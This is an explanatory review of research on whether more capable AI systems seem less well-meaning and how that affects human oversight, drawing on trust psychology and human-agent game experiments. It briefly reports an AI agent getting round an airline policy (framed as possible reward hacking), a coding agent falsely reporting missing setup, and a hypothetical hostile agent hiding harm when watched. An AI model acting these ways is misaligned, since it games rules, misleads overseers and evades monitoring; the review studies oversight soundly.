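# Does rising AI competence erode perceived benevolence and distort human oversight?

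## What does it mean to say that competence erodes perceived benevolence?

Perceived competence is how able a person thinks an agent is to achieve its goals, and perceived benevolence is how far the person thinks the agent wants good for them. Social psychologists have long studied how people judge each other on both, and researchers now ask the same questions about machines. One suspicion is that people read worse intentions into an artificial intelligence (AI) system as it becomes more skilled. That could matter for human oversight, in which people watch AI systems and step in when something goes wrong, because an overseer who misreads a system's motives may step in at the wrong times.

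A November 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, shows how the question arises. Anthropic ran the model on τ2-bench, a standard test in which models act as customer-service agents. In one scenario, a distressed airline customer wanted to move a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy did not allow, so the expected answer was a refusal. The model found that the policy let basic economy passengers change cabin and let passengers in other cabins change flights, so it proposed upgrading the customer first and then moving the flight. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the solution as insightful and legitimate, although the benchmark scored it as a failure. The company adds that in other settings, a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective in a way its makers did not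 intend.

The model's skill here is undisputed, but people can interpret it differently. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), which attributes the behaviour to apparent empathy for users in difficult circumstances. An airline manager reading the same transcript might see an agent that looks for loopholes. Similarly, when an AI partner in a game starts winning more often, its human teammate may wonder whether it has simply improved or has stopped playing for the team.

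### How psychologists divide up trust

Much of the vocabulary comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. The paper traces trustworthiness to perceptions of ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence within a specific domain, so a firm may trust a skilled analyst with figures but not with calling an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the party wants to do good to them, apart from any profit to itself, as when a mentor helps a protégé without being required to or rewarded for it. Integrity is the perception that the party follows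 principles the truster finds acceptable. Following a principle consistently is not enough, because it may be one that most people would not accept, such as seeking profit at all costs.

Mayer and colleagues hold that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently but are still related. The claim that competence erodes perceived benevolence depends on both points, because perceived competence can reduce perceived benevolence only if the two are distinct and connected.

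Mayer and colleagues also define benevolence as good will toward the person doing the judging, so ratings of it can depend on who is asked. In the airline case, the customer could fairly rate the agent high on benevolence while the airline, whose rule the agent had got around, lowered its rating on integrity. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people know little about the other party's intentions toward them, and benevolence to matter more as the two sides deal with each other. An experiment in which someone meets an AI partner for half an hour may therefore measure first impressions that a month of working together would change.

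Social psychologists more often use a two-way split. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, argue that people everywhere judge others on warmth (perceived intent) and competence (perceived ability). In research they review from Bogdan Wojciszke's laboratory, the two dimensions account for 82% of the variance in how people perceive everyday social behaviour. People tend to judge warmth first, and they judge a face's trustworthiness more reliably than its competence after seeing it for a tenth of a second.

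The two schemes match reasonably well. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, match ability to competence and benevolence to warmth. Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, apply warmth and competence to AI teammates, where warmth means the perception that the AI is well- or ill-intentioned toward the humans on its team. The fit is looser for warmth than for competence, though. Fiske and colleagues count sincerity, trustworthiness and morality as part of warmth, and much of that belongs under integrity in the 1995 model. A fall in warmth ratings can therefore mean "it doesn't care about me" or "it doesn't follow the rules", and these two judgments differ in the airline case.

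Warmth and competence are separate dimensions, but judgments of them can still be correlated. Fiske and colleagues report a modest positive correlation when people judge individuals, a halo effect in which one good trait raises the rating of another. They also report that the correlation is often negative when people judge social groups, so research on humans doesn't support a single prediction about machines.

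### Agency is not good will

Studies of AI often measure a separate concept, mind perception, which is how much of a mind, and what kind, people attribute to an entity. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Kismet was the only machine, and it long predates today's language models. Each survey asked about one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more.

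The ratings of 18 capacities fell into two groups, experience and agency. Experience included 11 capacities, such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. Agency included the other seven, which were self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Across the characters, judgments about who would more deserve punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22), while reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

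For the morality item on the agency list, respondents compared how capable characters were of doing right or wrong. Someone who credits an advanced AI with more agency therefore sees it as a better candidate for blame, but has not yet judged whether it means well. Agency also differs from autonomy, which is how far a system actually chooses its own means or goals.

### Four judgments that studies merge

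Saying that an agent is not benevolent means that it doesn't want good for the person judging it, but leaves open what it does want. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who has no great attachment to an employee and may use what he learns about the employee's mistakes in whatever way most helps the company. The employee has reason to be guarded, even though the manager isn't trying to harm anyone. An indifferent agent gives the person's welfare no weight, while a hostile one wants the person to come to harm. Hostile attribution means interpreting an agent's behaviour as driven by a wish to harm.

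A judgment of danger differs because it concerns what may happen rather than what anyone wants. A system can be dangerous because it is capable. A capable agent with access to a bank account and a badly worded goal can do a lot of damage with no ill will. A system can also be dangerous because it lacks ability, like the mentor in Mayer and colleagues' discussion who means well but does not know who in the firm should hear what, and so harms the protégé's career. Li and colleagues give an example that combines doubt about benevolence with fear of danger, but involves no hostility. People may accept that self-driving cars are technically proficient and still worry that the cars will put speed before safety, or protect themselves first in an emergency.

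Questionnaires blur these differences. If respondents rate how well-intentioned an AI is, from "not at all" to "very", the lowest rating could come from someone who thinks it has no intentions, someone who thinks it does not care about them, or someone who thinks it is working against them. Ratings of how threatening an AI seems may rise with its competence even when respondents' views of its motives have not changed. A finding that more competent systems seem "colder" or "more threatening" is therefore not enough to show that people see malice in them.

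The remedies also differ. Clearer instructions are the natural fix for an agent that has taken a rule too literally, but they would probably work less well on an agent trying to get around the rule. According to the system card passage that thezvi quotes, the airline workaround disappeared once the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to modification. That suggests an overly literal reading, though one behaviour in one test is thin evidence about motive.

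### The claim as a chain

The full claim is that when an AI becomes more skilled, people notice, that seeing it as more skilled makes them see it as less benevolent, and that this affects whether they decide to intervene. Each of these three links needs its own evidence.

1. From actual to perceived skill. Researchers have to vary how well the system really performs and then ask people how able they think it is. The link can fail. Few people can tell a very strong chess program from a slightly stronger one, and in the airline test a resourceful answer scored as a mistake.

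2. From perceived to intent. Researchers have to vary how skilled the system appears while holding the rest steady, and measure intent with questions that keep the four judgments apart. Holding the rest steady is hard. A stronger opponent also beats people more often, so their annoyance may be about losing. Influence can also run backwards. In a 1946 experiment by Solomon Asch that Fiske and colleagues describe, undergraduates formed impressions from lists of traits that differed in whether they included "warm" or "cold". A warm, intelligent person came across as wise and a cold, intelligent one as sly. Asch varied warmth, so the result shows perceived intent colouring the reading of ability, and a mere correlation between the two ratings cannot tell which came first.

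3. From perceived intent to intervention. Here researchers need two systems that people think equally able but differently motivated, and they need to record what people do (stop it, override it, leave it alone) as well as how much trust they report.

Even if every link in a chain like this is real, the overall effect can be small. Suppose, for illustration, that the effects are linear and that raising each variable by one standard deviation moves the next by 0.3 standard deviations. A one-standard-deviation rise in actual skill would then shift the tendency to intervene by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations, which is too small for most experiments to detect.

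Competence can also affect oversight without changing perceived intent. Li and colleagues note that people watch a system more closely after seeing it make errors, so a more skilled system may get less checking because it errs less. If skill also makes people more suspicious, the two effects would offset each other, and an experiment that measures only skill and intervention could find no effect even though both were present. This is a good reason to treat whether people see worse motives and whether they intervene wrongly as separate questions.

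Testing the claim requires comparing a stronger AI with a weaker one that is alike in every other way. Comparing an AI with a human does not test it, because the two may be equally skilled and still differ in their supposed capacity to feel, their accountability and their familiarity. If people then doubt the machine's motives, they may be reacting to its being a machine. Harris-Watson and colleagues come closer to the right comparison in their first study, where each participant watched a video and imagined adding one of eight AI teammates to a team. But they asked whether perceived warmth and competence make people receptive to an AI teammate (both did), not whether competence lowers warmth. Adding human partners is useful if their skill varies too, because a study with strong and weak partners of both kinds can show whether skill reduces perceived benevolence more for a machine than for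 a person.

### Oversight and its two errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act and, if necessary, intervene. A radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a brain scan and overrides it when it is wrong goes through all four steps. Perceived motive could plausibly affect how overseers interpret what they see. Gaube and colleagues say this interpretation depends partly on prior beliefs and on the perceived downsides of errors and interventions.

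The overseer need not be a specialist. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that AI agents now ask their users for approval as they work, which blurs the line between user and overseer. This is partly why studies of how people regard an AI partner are relevant to oversight. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act describes a more formal role. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking. Under the European Commission's timeline, the high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

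A person might let an AI agent book a holiday but approve each payment. Over-intervention means stopping or overriding the AI when letting it proceed would have been better. For example, the user might suspect a trick in an odd two-step booking and cancel it, when it was the cheapest booking the rules allowed. Under-intervention means letting the AI proceed when the user should have stopped or corrected it, such as by approving a hotel for the wrong week.

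Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's job as signal detection, which means telling real warning signs from noise. Over-intervention is a false alarm, and under-intervention is a miss. An overseer's record depends on how well she can tell good actions from bad ones and how much evidence she wants before she acts. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 10 ought to be stopped, and the overseer stops 20, including 8 of the bad ones. She has made 12 false alarms and 2 misses. If she is then told the agent is cunning and acts on less evidence, she might stop 40 actions, including all 10 bad ones, for 30 false alarms and no misses. She is intervening twice as often, but whether her oversight has got worse depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

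Measuring trust is different from measuring either error. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) quotes Okamura and Yamada's definition, in which over-trust is trust that exceeds a system's actual reliability and under-trust is trust that falls short of it. Both are states of mind, so a person can over-trust an agent for months without making an oversight error if nothing goes wrong.

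Real cases are less clear than the holiday booking. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although its own earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a piece of setup was missing when the code it had inspected contained it. After the first mistake, a supervisor could have taken over, checked the agent's later statements more carefully or let it carry on. If the supervisor had let it carry on without extra checks, the false report would have been caught only by luck. Taking over would have prevented the report, but the supervisor would never have learned whether the agent would have recovered by itself. Unnecessary interventions usually remove the evidence that they were unnecessary, so researchers who want to count them need tasks where they already know what the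 AI would have done next.

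## Why might greater skill make an agent look hostile, or kind?

Psychologists have described several ways an agent's ability can change what people think it wants. Most of this work is about how people judge each other. In these findings, an able agent can seem either more calculating or nicer than a clumsy one. The impression seems to depend on what the agent has just done and whom people are comparing it with.

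### Ability as evidence of intent

Suppose an AI assistant deletes a folder that its user needed. If the assistant mishandles files every week, the user will probably assume it made another mistake. If it has handled files for a year without error, a mistake is harder to believe, and the user may wonder what it was trying to do.

The Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider analysed this kind of reasoning in a 1958 book on the everyday concepts people use to explain behaviour, including "can" and "try". Roughly, people expect an action to succeed when the person can do it and tries to, so an observer who knows someone's ability can infer from the outcome whether they tried. If a strong swimmer fails to reach a drowning child in calm water, people will question the swimmer's motives more than they would a weak swimmer's. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, argue that later psychologists overlooked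 the 1958 book's central distinction, between what people cause intentionally and what they cause unintentionally.

People can apply this reasoning to things that are not alive. In 1944 Heider and his student Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly all of them treated the shapes as agents that loved, hated and fought. Malle and Ickes point out that Heider had planned the large triangle as a bully who intrudes on a pair of lovers, so the viewers were understanding a story he had put there. The film is therefore good evidence that people can recognise hostility in a shape designed to look hostile. It is much weaker evidence that they will see hostility in any machine, or that they project minds onto anything that moves, as psychologists often conclude from it.

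*People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) summarises research by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe on how skill and other factors affect whether people call a behaviour intentional. They found that people do so when the actor wants an outcome, believes the behaviour will lead to it, intends to act, has the skill to do it, and is aware of doing it. When asked to define "intentionally", participants reliably mentioned every factor except skill, which appeared only when they judged a concrete case. For example, if a man wanted a penny to land on heads, intended to make it do so, and got heads, participants agreed that he had done it intentionally only if there was enough evidence that he had learned how.

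The penny result is nearly thirty years old. In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar reports two preregistered replications, with 46 and 817 participants, of a different study by Malle and Knobe, on how closely people agree about which behaviours are intentional. That agreement held up well, but it doesn't bear directly on skill.

If the penny result is right, a clumsy agent that causes harm has an excuse that a skilled one lacks, but the excuse is only about control. A skilled assistant could have deleted the folder deliberately because it thought the contents were junk, without wanting to hurt anyone. Even if the act was intentional, concluding that the agent meant harm requires a further inference about what it wanted, and its skill alone doesn't support that inference.

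Skill itself may not be what makes an outcome seem intentional. In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien proposes that people call an outcome intentional when the agent's desire for it was a strong cause of it, meaning roughly that the outcome depended on the desire and would still have followed if circumstances had been slightly different. Skill makes success reliable in this way, but so can good odds. In experiments Quillien cites, people were more willing to say that a character intentionally got a pink gumball when the machine held mostly pink ones, although working the machine takes no skill. They were also more willing to say so when the character could have chosen another machine. This may matter for AI because a more capable system usually has more ways to do a job, and a user who sees a harmless alternative may find it harder to believe that the harm was unplanned.

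The moral weight of the outcome can matter too. In a 2003 study by Knobe that Quillien describes, a poor marksman shoots at his aunt and kills her by luck, and participants judged that he had killed her intentionally. Other researchers dispute how to interpret the case. If moral weight does explain the result, people should judge skilled and clumsy agents more alike when the harm is grave and the motive is already plain.

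Skill can also attract blame even when no one suspects bad intent. In *Blame the Skilled*, Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado asked 52 people to judge pairs of darts players, where a pair won if at least one of them hit the centre. In practice throws shown to participants beforehand, skilled players hit the centre 15 times out of 20 and unskilled players 6 times. When a pair lost, average blame was 6.4 out of 10 for skilled players and 5.69 for unskilled players. When a pair won, credit hardly differed (6.13 against 6.05). Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that a loss makes people imagine how things could have gone better, and a hit by a good player is easy to imagine. However, 19 of the 52 participants blamed the skilled players less.

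Presumably nobody thought the good players missed on purpose. So if people blame a skilled AI more than a weak one for the same failure, it may only be because they expected more of it.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an agent's skill could change a reasonable observer's judgment of its intentions. The numbers here are only illustrative.

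The observer starts with a probability of 0.10 that an agent is hostile and 0.90 that it is benign. A clumsy agent does harm fairly often whatever it wants, with probability 0.30 per act if benign and 0.40 if hostile. After one harm, the probability that it is hostile is:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.04 / 0.31 ≈ 0.13

An observer learns very little when an unskilled agent causes harm, because the harm was nearly as likely whether the agent was benign or hostile. A skilled agent does what it sets out to do, so suppose it causes harm with probability 0.02 if benign and 0.90 if hostile. If the observer starts with a 0.10 probability that the agent is hostile, one harmful act raises it to about 0.83. A single harmless act instead lowers it to about 0.01, because a hostile agent this able would probably have done some damage.

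This reassurance assumes that a hostile agent acts on its hostility whenever it can. But a skilled agent might also be good at hiding what it wants. Suppose a skilled, hostile agent does harm with a probability of only 0.05 when it knows someone is watching.

| Agent | Chance of harm if benign | Chance of harm if hostile | Probability hostile after a harm | Probability hostile after a harmless act |
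|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.087 |
| Skilled | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Skilled, careful when watched | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.097 |

A harmless act under observation now leaves the probability of hostility at 0.097, almost exactly where it began. It is slightly less reassuring than a harmless act by the clumsy agent. If acts are independent, the observer would need more than 70 of these watched harmless acts to become as confident as one unwatched act would make her. Skill therefore makes bad outcomes more telling, but it makes good outcomes more telling only if concealment is unlikely. (Concealment weakens the evidence from harm as well, to 0.22, since an agent that was hiding its hostility would have tried not to be caught. That is still more than the clumsy agent's 0.13.)

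This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is the starting probability that the agent is hostile. An observer who begins at 0.01 instead of 0.10 ends up at 0.31 after a harm by the skilled agent, so people who see the same incident can reasonably disagree about it. The second is that the agent must be either benign or hostile, when it could also be indifferent to the observer's interests. If she starts at 0.60 for benign, 0.30 for indifferent and 0.10 for hostile, and a skilled indifferent agent does harm with probability 0.30, then one harm leaves hostile and indifferent at about 0.47 each and benign at 0.06. She has good reason to stop thinking of the agent as benevolent, but no more reason to think it hostile than indifferent. Observers who don't consider indifference will see too much malice in skilled agents.

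### The abler of two looks colder

In the Bayesian example, skill matters only once the agent has acted. Compensation is the tendency, when people compare two targets, to rate the more competent one as less warm and the warmer one as less competent. It can make an able agent look colder than a less able one even when both have treated people equally well.

*Fundamental dimensions of social judgment* (Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues, 2005) reports the experiments that established the compensation effect. Yzerbyt, who took part in that research, describes the design in *The Dimensional Compensation Model* (2018). Participants read descriptions of 32 behaviours, half by members of a "Blue" group and half by members of a "Green" group. In the version that varied competence, eight of each group's behaviours concerned competence, of which six were positive for one group and six were negative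 for the other. The evidence about warmth was the same for both groups, with two positive and two negative behaviours each. Participants sorted the behaviours by group, wrote a short text about each group, and rated both groups on scales such as "skilled" and "caring".

Participants who read about two groups rated the more competent one as less warm, although nothing they had read supported this. The larger the difference in competence a participant saw, the larger the difference in warmth in favor of the less competent group. When the researchers varied warmth instead, participants rated the warmer group as less competent. *Compensation between warmth and competence* (Kervyn de Meerendré, Yzerbyt and Judd, 2010) reports that the effect is confined to these two dimensions, so it isn't a general habit of balancing good ratings with bad ones.

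The effect depends on comparison. When Judd and colleagues had each participant rate only one of the groups, the competent group received slightly higher warmth ratings than the incompetent one, which hints at the opposite effect. Comparison also shifts ratings of real countries. In another experiment that Yzerbyt reviews, people saw Canada as more competent than warm after rating Brazil, but as more warm than competent after rating Japan.

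This finding complicates research on AI, because a study that shows each participant a strong and a weak system could find that skill makes AI look colder, while a study that shows each participant only one of the same two systems could find the reverse. Similarly, someone who has just switched from an older assistant to a more capable one can compare the two, while a new user may have nothing to compare theirs with.

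Why people compensate is not well understood. Yzerbyt argues that members of a lower-status group claim warmth for themselves because it lets them keep some self-esteem while conceding that the other group is more able. In one experiment, members of a low-status group stopped compensating when they first had a chance to affirm their own worth. People outperformed by a machine might well console themselves in the same way ("it's faster, but it doesn't care about the patients"). But self-esteem can't be the only reason people compensate, since the participants who judged the Blue and Green groups belonged to neither.

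### Envy and threatened status

People sometimes have a personal stake in how able someone else is. In Fiske and colleagues' account of social perception, groups seen as competent but cold tend to attract envy, and the stereotypes that go with envy are often about the group's motives. Yzerbyt mentions hostile sexism, which casts women as skilled but sly and ill-intentioned.

When an able rival outdoes someone at a thing they care about, the mechanism would run roughly as follows. The person feels that their standing or livelihood is at risk and resents the rival for it. Resentment is easier to justify against someone with bad intentions than against someone who is merely better, so the person comes to think worse of the rival's motives. If this is right, the suspicion should depend on what the observer stands to lose. A translator who is losing commissions should think worse of a translation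 system's motives than a tourist who uses it to read menus, even if both rate its ability equally.

Comparing ratings with and without conflict helps to distinguish threat from compensation. In an experiment that Yzerbyt reviews, psychology students rated their own department and one other, which ranged from auxiliary nursing to medicine. Some of them believed that the other department might take over their building. Students who didn't face this threat compensated when the departments differed in status, but those who did favoured their own department on both competence and warmth. A person who feels threatened by an AI may therefore disparage both its abilities and its intentions, whereas compensation requires them to accept that it is competent.

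Curșeu and Radu (2026), in *Beyond the Machine*, apply similar ideas to AI. They propose that human-like signs of ability can make a system seem useful, but can also make people feel that it is superior to them and threatens their identity, especially if it acts autonomously. They also draw on an older theory that threat makes people process information more rigidly. A threatened person might then be slow to notice evidence that an AI is harmless. The paper is conceptual and offers propositions to test, but no data.

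Envy may not carry over to machines. People tend to envy those they compare themselves with, and few accountants, for example, resent a spreadsheet for adding faster. The threat may also be unrelated to the AI's intentions. The translator could fear for her income and be angry with the agencies that stopped calling her, yet still think of the system as a tool with no intentions.

### Reading character from a machine's behaviour

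When people explain what someone did, they tend to infer an attitude that matches the behaviour, even when the situation is enough to explain it. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias. For example, people who hear a debater defend a position will often assume she believes it, even though the organisers assigned it to her. AI systems act on instructions and within rules that others set, so people with a strong correspondence bias towards them could mistake an employer's policy for the machine's ill will.

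Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots*, tested this with 231 American adults. Each watched a one-minute speech about legalising medical marijuana, given by either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot programmed to deliver the same script with similar gestures. The speech argued either for legalisation, which about nine in ten Americans favoured, or against it. The researchers told participants that the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it. Participants then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

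The human's average rating was 5.52 after the popular speech and 3.89 after the unpopular one. The robot's ratings were 5.78 and 2.56, a gap about twice as wide. Most of the difference between the gaps came from the unpopular speech. Participants thought the robot was more committed to a view they disliked than a person who had spoken the same words, but for a view they shared, the difference was not significant. They were also more confident about what the robot believed than about what the person believed. Telling participants that the position had been assigned barely changed the attitudes they attributed to either speaker.

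That last result is open to doubt because the attention check that Edwards and Edwards describe asked which side the speaker took but not whether the speaker had chosen it, so some participants may not have noticed that the speech was assigned. Some must have noticed, because participants liked the robot better when its unpopular speech was assigned (4.71 out of 7) than when it was chosen (3.91). For the human speaker, assignment had no significant effect on liking. People seem to have made some allowance for the robot's instructions when deciding whether they liked it, but not when deciding what it believed.

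Edwards and Edwards suggest an explanation under which this is hardly a bias. People may assume that a programmed machine has no private opinions that could differ from its behaviour, so its behaviour is its attitude. A human who argues against legalisation on request might secretly disagree, but it isn't clear what it would mean for Pepper to do so. If participants thought this way, "the robot opposes legalisation" means less than it would about a person, and "the robot is hostile" might mean less too.

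The experiment measured opinions about a policy, not ill will towards the participant, and Pepper was reciting a script, unlike a current AI agent that plans its own steps. Still, the results give a reason to expect that people will read disagreeable behaviour by a machine as the machine's own, whatever its level of skill. Skill could strengthen this tendency, because a capable system seems more like a source of its actions. It could also weaken it, if people come to believe that advanced systems can hold back what they think, as humans do. The experiment did not vary skill, so it does not show which effect to expect.

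### The halo effect

The mechanisms so far mostly count against a skilled agent, but the halo effect favours it. People who have formed a good general impression of an agent tend to assume that its unknown qualities are good too. An AI that writes elegant code may seem thoughtful and decent simply because the code is impressive.

The main support for this is the positive correlation between competence and warmth that Fiske and colleagues report in judgments of individuals. An experiment by Judd and colleagues is more relevant to the claim about AI because it varied competence and measured warmth. When people in that experiment rated a single group, greater competence raised the group's perceived warmth only slightly.

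People can think of an AI system as an individual or as a member of a group. A user who talks to one assistant every day may judge it much as she would a colleague, so its ability should count in its favour. When a pollster asks her about "AI" in general, she may think of machines as a group set against humans, and then their ability could count against them. She could therefore sincerely describe her own assistant as kind even if she describes AI in general as cold.

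The halo effect and reasoning about intent both predict that a skilled AI which helps people will seem well-meaning, so a study of helpful systems can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when people know about an AI's ability but have not seen it treat anyone well or badly. If people are told only that a system scores highly on a medical exam, the halo effect should make them think it kinder, while reasoning about intent should not, because they have seen no conduct from which to infer its motives. The predictions also differ after a skilled AI causes harm. The halo effect should make people judge it more leniently ("it must have had a reason"), while reasoning about intent should make them judge it more harshly.

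### Predictions for a skilled AI

The table compares a skilled AI with a weaker one, except in the row on correspondence bias, which compares it with a human. Many entries extend findings about people to machines and could be wrong.

| Mechanism | When it helps | When it harms | When it competes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about intent | Seems well-meaning, unless people suspect concealment | Seems deliberate, and perhaps hostile | The other side's losses seem intended, though the aim may only be to win |
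| Compensation | Seems colder if a weaker system is there for comparison | Seems colder still beside a weaker system | Fades, as people mark a rival down on both ability and warmth |
| Envy and status threat | Little effect, unless the help shows someone up | Seems ill-intentioned, mainly to people with something to lose | Strongest effect: seems ill-intentioned and less able than it is |
| Correspondence bias | Little different from a human | Seems to reflect the machine's own attitude, even under instructions | Seems aggressive by nature, even if the rules require it to compete |
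| Halo effect | Seems kind | Seems to have slipped, or to have had a good reason | Seems a worthy opponent |

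## Do people see more skilled AI partners as less well-meaning?

Few experiments have varied an AI partner's skill and then asked people to judge its intentions. In the few that come close, skill probably makes a selfish AI seem colder, while a helpful AI seems warmer when it is more skilled. These results don't show that people generally see more skilled AI partners as less well-meaning. Much of the evidence is also about which partners people prefer or trust, and a person can avoid a strong opponent without thinking it means harm.

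### A game in which interests conflict

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024), in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, ran three experiments with Coins, a computer game in which the players' interests partly conflict (a mixed-motive game). Two players move around a small room and pick up coins, each of which matches one player's colour. A player earns a point for picking up any coin, so in the short run a player always gains by taking one within reach. But taking a coin in the other player's colour also deducts two points from the other player. For the second and third experiments, McKee and colleagues added two points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points.

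| Coin picked up | Study 1 | Studies 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Own colour | +1 for the player, 0 for the other | +3 for the player, +2 for the other |
| Other player's colour | +1 for the player, −2 for the other | +3 for the player, 0 for the other |

In Study 1, taking a coin of one's own colour raises the pair's combined score by one point, and taking one of the other player's coins lowers it by one. If both players take every coin they can, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Both do better if they take only coins of their own colour.

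The AI players were small neural networks that learned Coins by playing it against themselves. They couldn't talk, and they were far simpler than today's language models. (An earlier version of the work appeared at a conference in 2022.) In training, each agent learned to maximise the following quantity:

own points × cos θ + other player's points × sin θ

McKee and colleagues set the angle θ to 0° for selfish agents, which multiplies their own points by 1 and the other player's by 0. They set it to 45° for prosocial agents, which multiplies both by about 0.71. Under the Study 1 payoffs, a selfish agent gains 1 from any coin. A prosocial agent gains 0.71 from a coin of its own colour but loses 0.71 by taking one of the other player's, because the other player loses twice as many points as the agent gains. In training, the prosocial agents learned to avoid the other player's coins and the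 selfish ones did not.

McKee and colleagues made an agent less skilled by giving each of its moves a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one. This produced four agents: skilled and less skilled versions of both the selfish agent and the prosocial agent.

In Study 1 (101 participants) and Study 2 (99), participants played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each agent. After each round they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent it was, and after every second round they said which of the last two agents they preferred. In Study 3 (301 participants), each person played a round with a single agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Participants in all three studies earned a bonus for their points, so a bad partner cost them a little money.

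### Did skill make the agents seem colder?

Participants in Study 1 rated the skilled agents as more competent than the clumsy ones, with averages of 3.53 and 3.00 (the mean of "competent" and "intelligent"). Selfishness had by far the largest effect on ratings of warmth (the mean of "warm" and "well-intentioned"). Selfish agents averaged 1.75 and prosocial agents 3.52.

Skill had a much smaller overall effect on warmth. Clumsy agents averaged 2.73 and skilled agents 2.55 in Study 1, and the gap was similar in Study 2 (2.76 against 2.52). The difference in Study 3 was not significant. That would fit the compensation effect, since people in Study 3 had no second agent to compare theirs with. But Study 3 also collected one set of ratings per person instead of 12, so it could easily have missed a gap this small.

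These averages combine different effects of skill for the selfish and prosocial agents. The interaction between skill and selfishness was statistically significant in all three studies. Its size can be inferred from the published averages and test statistics, but its direction can't. If the more plausible direction is correct, the skilled selfish agent seemed colder than the clumsy selfish one, by about 0.6 points in Study 1 and 0.8 in Study 2, while the skilled prosocial agent seemed slightly warmer than the clumsy prosocial one, by about 0.2 and 0.4 points. In Study 3, both differences would be about 0.3 points, too small to be convincing for either kind of agent alone.

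If the interaction were in the opposite direction, skill would have made the selfish agent seem slightly warmer and the prosocial agent much colder, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Participants preferred the less skilled selfish agent to the skilled one, and perceived warmth was the best predictor of their preferences. Random moves also made the prosocial agent worse at avoiding the other player's coins, which should have made it seem less kind.

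The Coins studies probably contain a case in which greater skill lowered perceived benevolence, but this effect may not have come from beliefs about skill. Random moves made the clumsy selfish agent collect fewer coins, including fewer of the participant's. A participant who ignored skill and counted only stolen coins would therefore have rated the skilled selfish agent as colder. To separate these explanations, a study would need to compare a skilled and a clumsy agent that took equally many of the participant's coins, perhaps because the clumsy one had more of them within reach. If people still saw the skilled agent as less well-meaning, they would be treating its skill as evidence of intent, as in the reasoning Heider described.

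### Preferring a weaker partner

In the best-known result from the Coins studies, McKee and colleagues used how warm and how competent a participant thought two agents were to predict which one the participant would prefer. They report the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of preferring an agent double with each extra point on the scale, and a ratio below 1 means that the odds fall.

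| | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, stated preference | 2.23 | 0.78 |
| Study 2, stated preference | 2.63 | 0.81 |
| Study 3, choice to play again | 2.10 | No significant effect (p = 0.88) |

When two agents seemed equally warm, participants in the first two studies tended to favour the one they thought less competent. With each extra point of perceived competence, an agent's odds of being favoured fell by about a fifth. In Study 3, where participants decided whether to play with the agent again, its perceived competence had no detectable effect on their decision.

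The model holds perceived warmth constant, so the competence figure measures how competence affects an agent's appeal after accounting for people's view of its intentions. These figures therefore can't show that competence made the agents seem less benevolent. Someone could think two agents equally kind and still pick the weaker one because it leaves more coins on the floor.

Losing points does not seem to fully explain this preference, however. When McKee and colleagues added each participant's own score to the model, people still leaned towards the agent that seemed less competent, although this effect was smaller than that of warmth or score. One possible reason is that people partly mistook selfishness for competence. Participants rated selfish agents as more competent than prosocial ones in both Study 1 (3.42 against 3.10) and Study 2 (3.35 against 3.09). McKee and colleagues suggest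 that their instructions may have put participants in an adversarial frame of mind. If "competent" partly meant "ruthless" to participants, their apparent dislike of skill may partly be a dislike of ruthlessness. McKee and colleagues also suggest that the pattern may be specific to the four agents they built.

Participants' descriptions of the agents are another reason not to overinterpret the preference for weaker partners. In Studies 2 and 3, people wrote slightly more positively about agents they had rated as more competent, but in Study 1 the relationship was not significant.

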